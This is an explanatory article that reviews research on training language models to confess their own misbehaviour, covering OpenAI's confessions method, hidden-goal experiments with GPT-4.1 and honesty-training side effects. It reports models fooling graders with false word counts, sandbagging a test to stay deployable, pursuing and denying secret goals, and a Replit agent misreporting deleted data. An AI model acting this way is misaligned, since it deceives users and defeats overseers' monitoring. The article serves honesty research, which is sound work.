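The condition is plausible for blatant cheating but less so for subtle faults. Suppose a grader notices a particular fault only 2% of the time and misunderstands a true admission of it 10% of the time. A false "this is fine" would then succeed 98% of the time, and an honest confession 90%. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues similarly objects that checking "this is fine" is as hard as checking the original answer. A model could also confess to a trivial fault and claim it was the worst one.

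OpenAI tested the argument on word-count tasks like the chef's letter, using one weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model fooled the grader more often with false labels in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of its failures. So the grader was good enough to reward honest confessions.

This was a favorable case because a wrong word count is easy to confirm once somebody points to the sentence. The researchers also didn't repeat the experiment without rewarding confessions, and a model that learns to use a trick may get better at describing it even without that reward.

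### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that differed from its training and were designed to provoke it to cheat, break instructions or make up facts. Averaged over these tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all responses, so it doesn't show how often the model confessed when it had misbehaved. The model would have left about 9% of its misbehavior unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of its responses, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

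*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of OpenAI's paper, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its failures in 11 of 12 evaluations. The table shows the combined results of five evaluations that tested whether the model made up facts. The figures are shares of all answers.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not make anything up | 11.0% | 42.2% |

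By these figures, the model confessed to 93% of its fabrications, and it also confessed to fabrication in 21% of the answers that contained none. The shares add up to only 95.3%, but if the missing 4.7% were all fabrications without a confession, the first rate would still be 84%.

According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't detect its own mistake. This limits how much confessions can reduce overreliance. A model that guesses at an obscure date may have some sign that it is guessing, but a model that has learned the wrong date has no guess to report. The same would apply to the Replit agent's claim that deleted data could not be recovered, if the agent had no information to the contrary.

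Confessions also have a fixed structure, so they can miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to an automated monitor that had to detect, for example, whether a hint had influenced an answer. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped. But confessions still worked when the model answered without any written reasoning.

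### What the training added

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat better round of training. Another model judged whether each confession admitted the misbehavior that the test was designed to provoke.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because most of its confessions were already right. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report breaking a specific instruction. Before training, it had more often reported being unsure whether it had misbehaved.

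The Center for AI Safety's newsletter item *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* says the trained model was "much more likely" to confess. That may overstate the training's effect, since GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it.

One test included a statement that the developer would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%, which gave the model a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. The model seemed to get worse on this test after training, because fewer of its confessions counted as full admissions. Barak and colleagues found that most of the misses were borderline. The model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. This omission matters because the motive distinguishes deliberate underperformance from ordinary error.

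The overall improvement may have come from thoroughness rather than honesty. The tests encouraged misbehavior in the main answer, but most gave the model no obvious reason to lie about it afterward. When the researchers examined missed confessions, they found no deliberate omissions by either the trained or the original model. Their grader also tended to prefer longer confessions, which have more chances to mention the right fault.

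The model can't simply have learned what the training grader liked, because the grader in the tests had different instructions. In the word-count experiment, confessions also became more accurate while the model was learning to give answers that deceived the grader. A more thorough report would be useful to a reader even if the model had not become more honest. But to show that training makes a model more honest, researchers would have to start with one that lies when they question it.

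### Training a model to admit factual mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations based on 385 school-level questions. The assistant answered correctly in half of the conversations and falsely in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly. The model therefore learned both to give false answers and to admit to them.

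The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with an ordinary goal and a secret one. In one task, it had to book flights for visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. The system prompt included an instruction to keep the second goal confidential. Afterward, the researchers asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. After the training, it nearly always admitted having one, and it wrongly claimed one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before. The model still pursued its hidden goals about as successfully as it had before the training.

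This is a surprisingly large jump from school questions to secret instructions, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. The order to keep the goal secret came from the system prompt, and the training made the model less likely to follow system prompts. When a user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause. The hidden goals were also written in the prompt, and it might be harder for a model to report a goal it had picked up during training.

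### The admissions spread only if the model learned to give false answers

Li and colleagues changed the training data to find out what made the admissions carry over. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained the model only on the admissions and not on the false answers that came before them.

They also tried very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to call this answer false, which was correct, it mostly did not carry over to admitting hidden goals. When they trained it to call the answer true, which was wrong but matched what the model seemed to believe, much of the carryover returned. The model apparently learned to report its beliefs rather than to recognize its errors. That would help users when the model knows it is guessing, but not when it believes its wrong answer.

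Teaching a model to give false answers can make it get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li measured this effect and looked for a way to avoid it. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers from outside the model that it would never have given itself ("off policy"), and another on its own mistakes. The table shows two of their results. The first is the error rate on questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. The second comes from tests in which the model was told to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. It is the rate at which the model disowned wrong answers minus the rate at which it disowned right ones.

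| | Errors on questions it normally gets right | Gap in disowning wrong and right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9% | 5 points |
| Trained on its own mistakes | 11% | 5 points |
| Trained on outside answers | 48% | 48 points |

The copy trained on its own mistakes stayed accurate but was no more honest under pressure than the original model. It also did much worse than the other copy at disclosing hidden goals. The other copy did become more honest, but it answered nearly half of the questions wrong, too many for an assistant. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing.

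They also tested why the model's own mistakes worked so poorly. One possible explanation was that the model believed those mistakes, so training taught it to disown things it thought were true. But mistakes the model made often worked about as badly as ones it made only occasionally. The experiments used a single model and mostly a single training run, so the cause remains unclear.

A developer could keep the honest copy separate from the assistant. Li and colleagues had ordinary GPT-4.1 do the tasks, then asked the fine-tuned copy about the record of that work. The copy detected hidden goals slightly less well and recovered fewer details than when it had done the tasks itself, but it still did far better than GPT-4.1 without the training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a small add-on to the model for honest reporting and switches it off while the model writes its main answer, so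 training the add-on can't make the main answers worse. OpenAI's confessions don't have this safeguard, because the same model writes both the answer and the confession.

### Whether honesty in one place spreads to another

Training for honest reports could work in two ways. It could correct lies the model would otherwise tell, or it could teach the model to always tell the truth in one kind of output, whatever it says elsewhere. OpenAI hopes for the second, which would be more valuable because the reports would still be honest when the main answer was deceptive.

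Evidence for the second is thin. Anthropic's researchers also trained models to be honest inside a marked block of text, but the models still lied there about the things they had learned to lie about in ordinary replies. This training worked no better than training the model to be more honest in normal conversation and then asking it to use the block. The OpenAI researchers remain cautiously optimistic, partly because they can train confessions on ordinary tasks and at a much larger scale.

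Dishonesty may not be a single trait either. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually had almost the same side effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted facts the models had learned led to little dishonesty on unrelated topics. If training a model to state falsehoods in one area doesn't make it generally deceptive, training it to admit them in one area might not make it generally honest. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes does, so the details of the training seem to matter a lot.

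How often a model reports its own failures can also change during later training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to combine four numbers into a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5, 6 and 8. The model had already learned to report when it had failed, but the new training rewarded only correct answers. They repeated this training 20 times with different random choices. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but reported between 26% and 90% of their failures.

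In another test, Feng and colleagues measured how often models used the phrase "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt did, 19 of the 20 final models followed the rule perfectly. These results support OpenAI's choice to reward confessions directly instead of hoping that honest reporting survives other training. They also mean that a good result from one training run may not hold for the next model, even if it is just as capable.

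Developers could also make confessions less reliable by using them to train the model not to cheat, because confessing would again lead to a penalty. The Center for AI Safety warns that such training can favor both models that behave well and models that misbehave and hide it.

### What a user would get from a confession

A user could learn something from a confession that the answer leaves out. OpenAI found that the model sometimes confessed to misbehavior it had hidden in its main answer. In the chef's example, the letter included reassuring word counts, but a user who read the confession would learn that they were wrong.

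However, OpenAI designed confessions mainly for monitoring and diagnosis. They are requested through a system message, which developers normally write, so an ordinary user might never see a confession. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* suggests confessions could provide an audit trail for regulators, auditors and a company's own risk team.

The figures on made-up facts give a rough idea of how much users might benefit if a product did display the confessions. Out of 100 answers, a user who accepted everything would accept about 42 fabrications. Setting aside every answer with a confession would reduce that to 3, but the user would also set aside about 11 sound answers.

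In everyday use, a larger share of confessions would be false, because those tests were designed to provoke fabrication. Suppose only 5 answers in 100 contained something made up, and the model confessed at the same rates as before. It would confess to nearly all 5, but also to about 20 of the 95 sound answers, so four out of five confessions would be false. Users might soon ignore them, as they may ignore constant disclaimers. The model might well make fewer false confessions on easier questions, but that would need testing.

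Another problem is that a confession comes after the answer, when a user may already have copied the code or sent the email. A product could hold back the answer until the confession was ready, but users would have to wait longer. It could also turn the confession into a short warning above the answer, such as "I guessed the date in the second paragraph." This would be more specific than an ordinary disclaimer and would show the user what to check.

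Showing confessions to users could also undermine the separation of rewards. If users rate an answer lower after reading that it contains a guess, and the developer trains the model on those ratings, the confession affects the main answer's reward. To prevent this, the developer would need to collect ratings from people who hadn't seen the confession.

No published study seems to have tested how confessions affect reliance. Blanchard and colleagues review experiments on explanations, sources, confidence markers and warnings, which users usually see together with the answer. To test confessions, researchers could give people the same answers with no confession, with one shown immediately, and with one shown after they had made a decision. They would then need to count how many wrong answers people accepted or went back to correct, and how many right ones they gave up.
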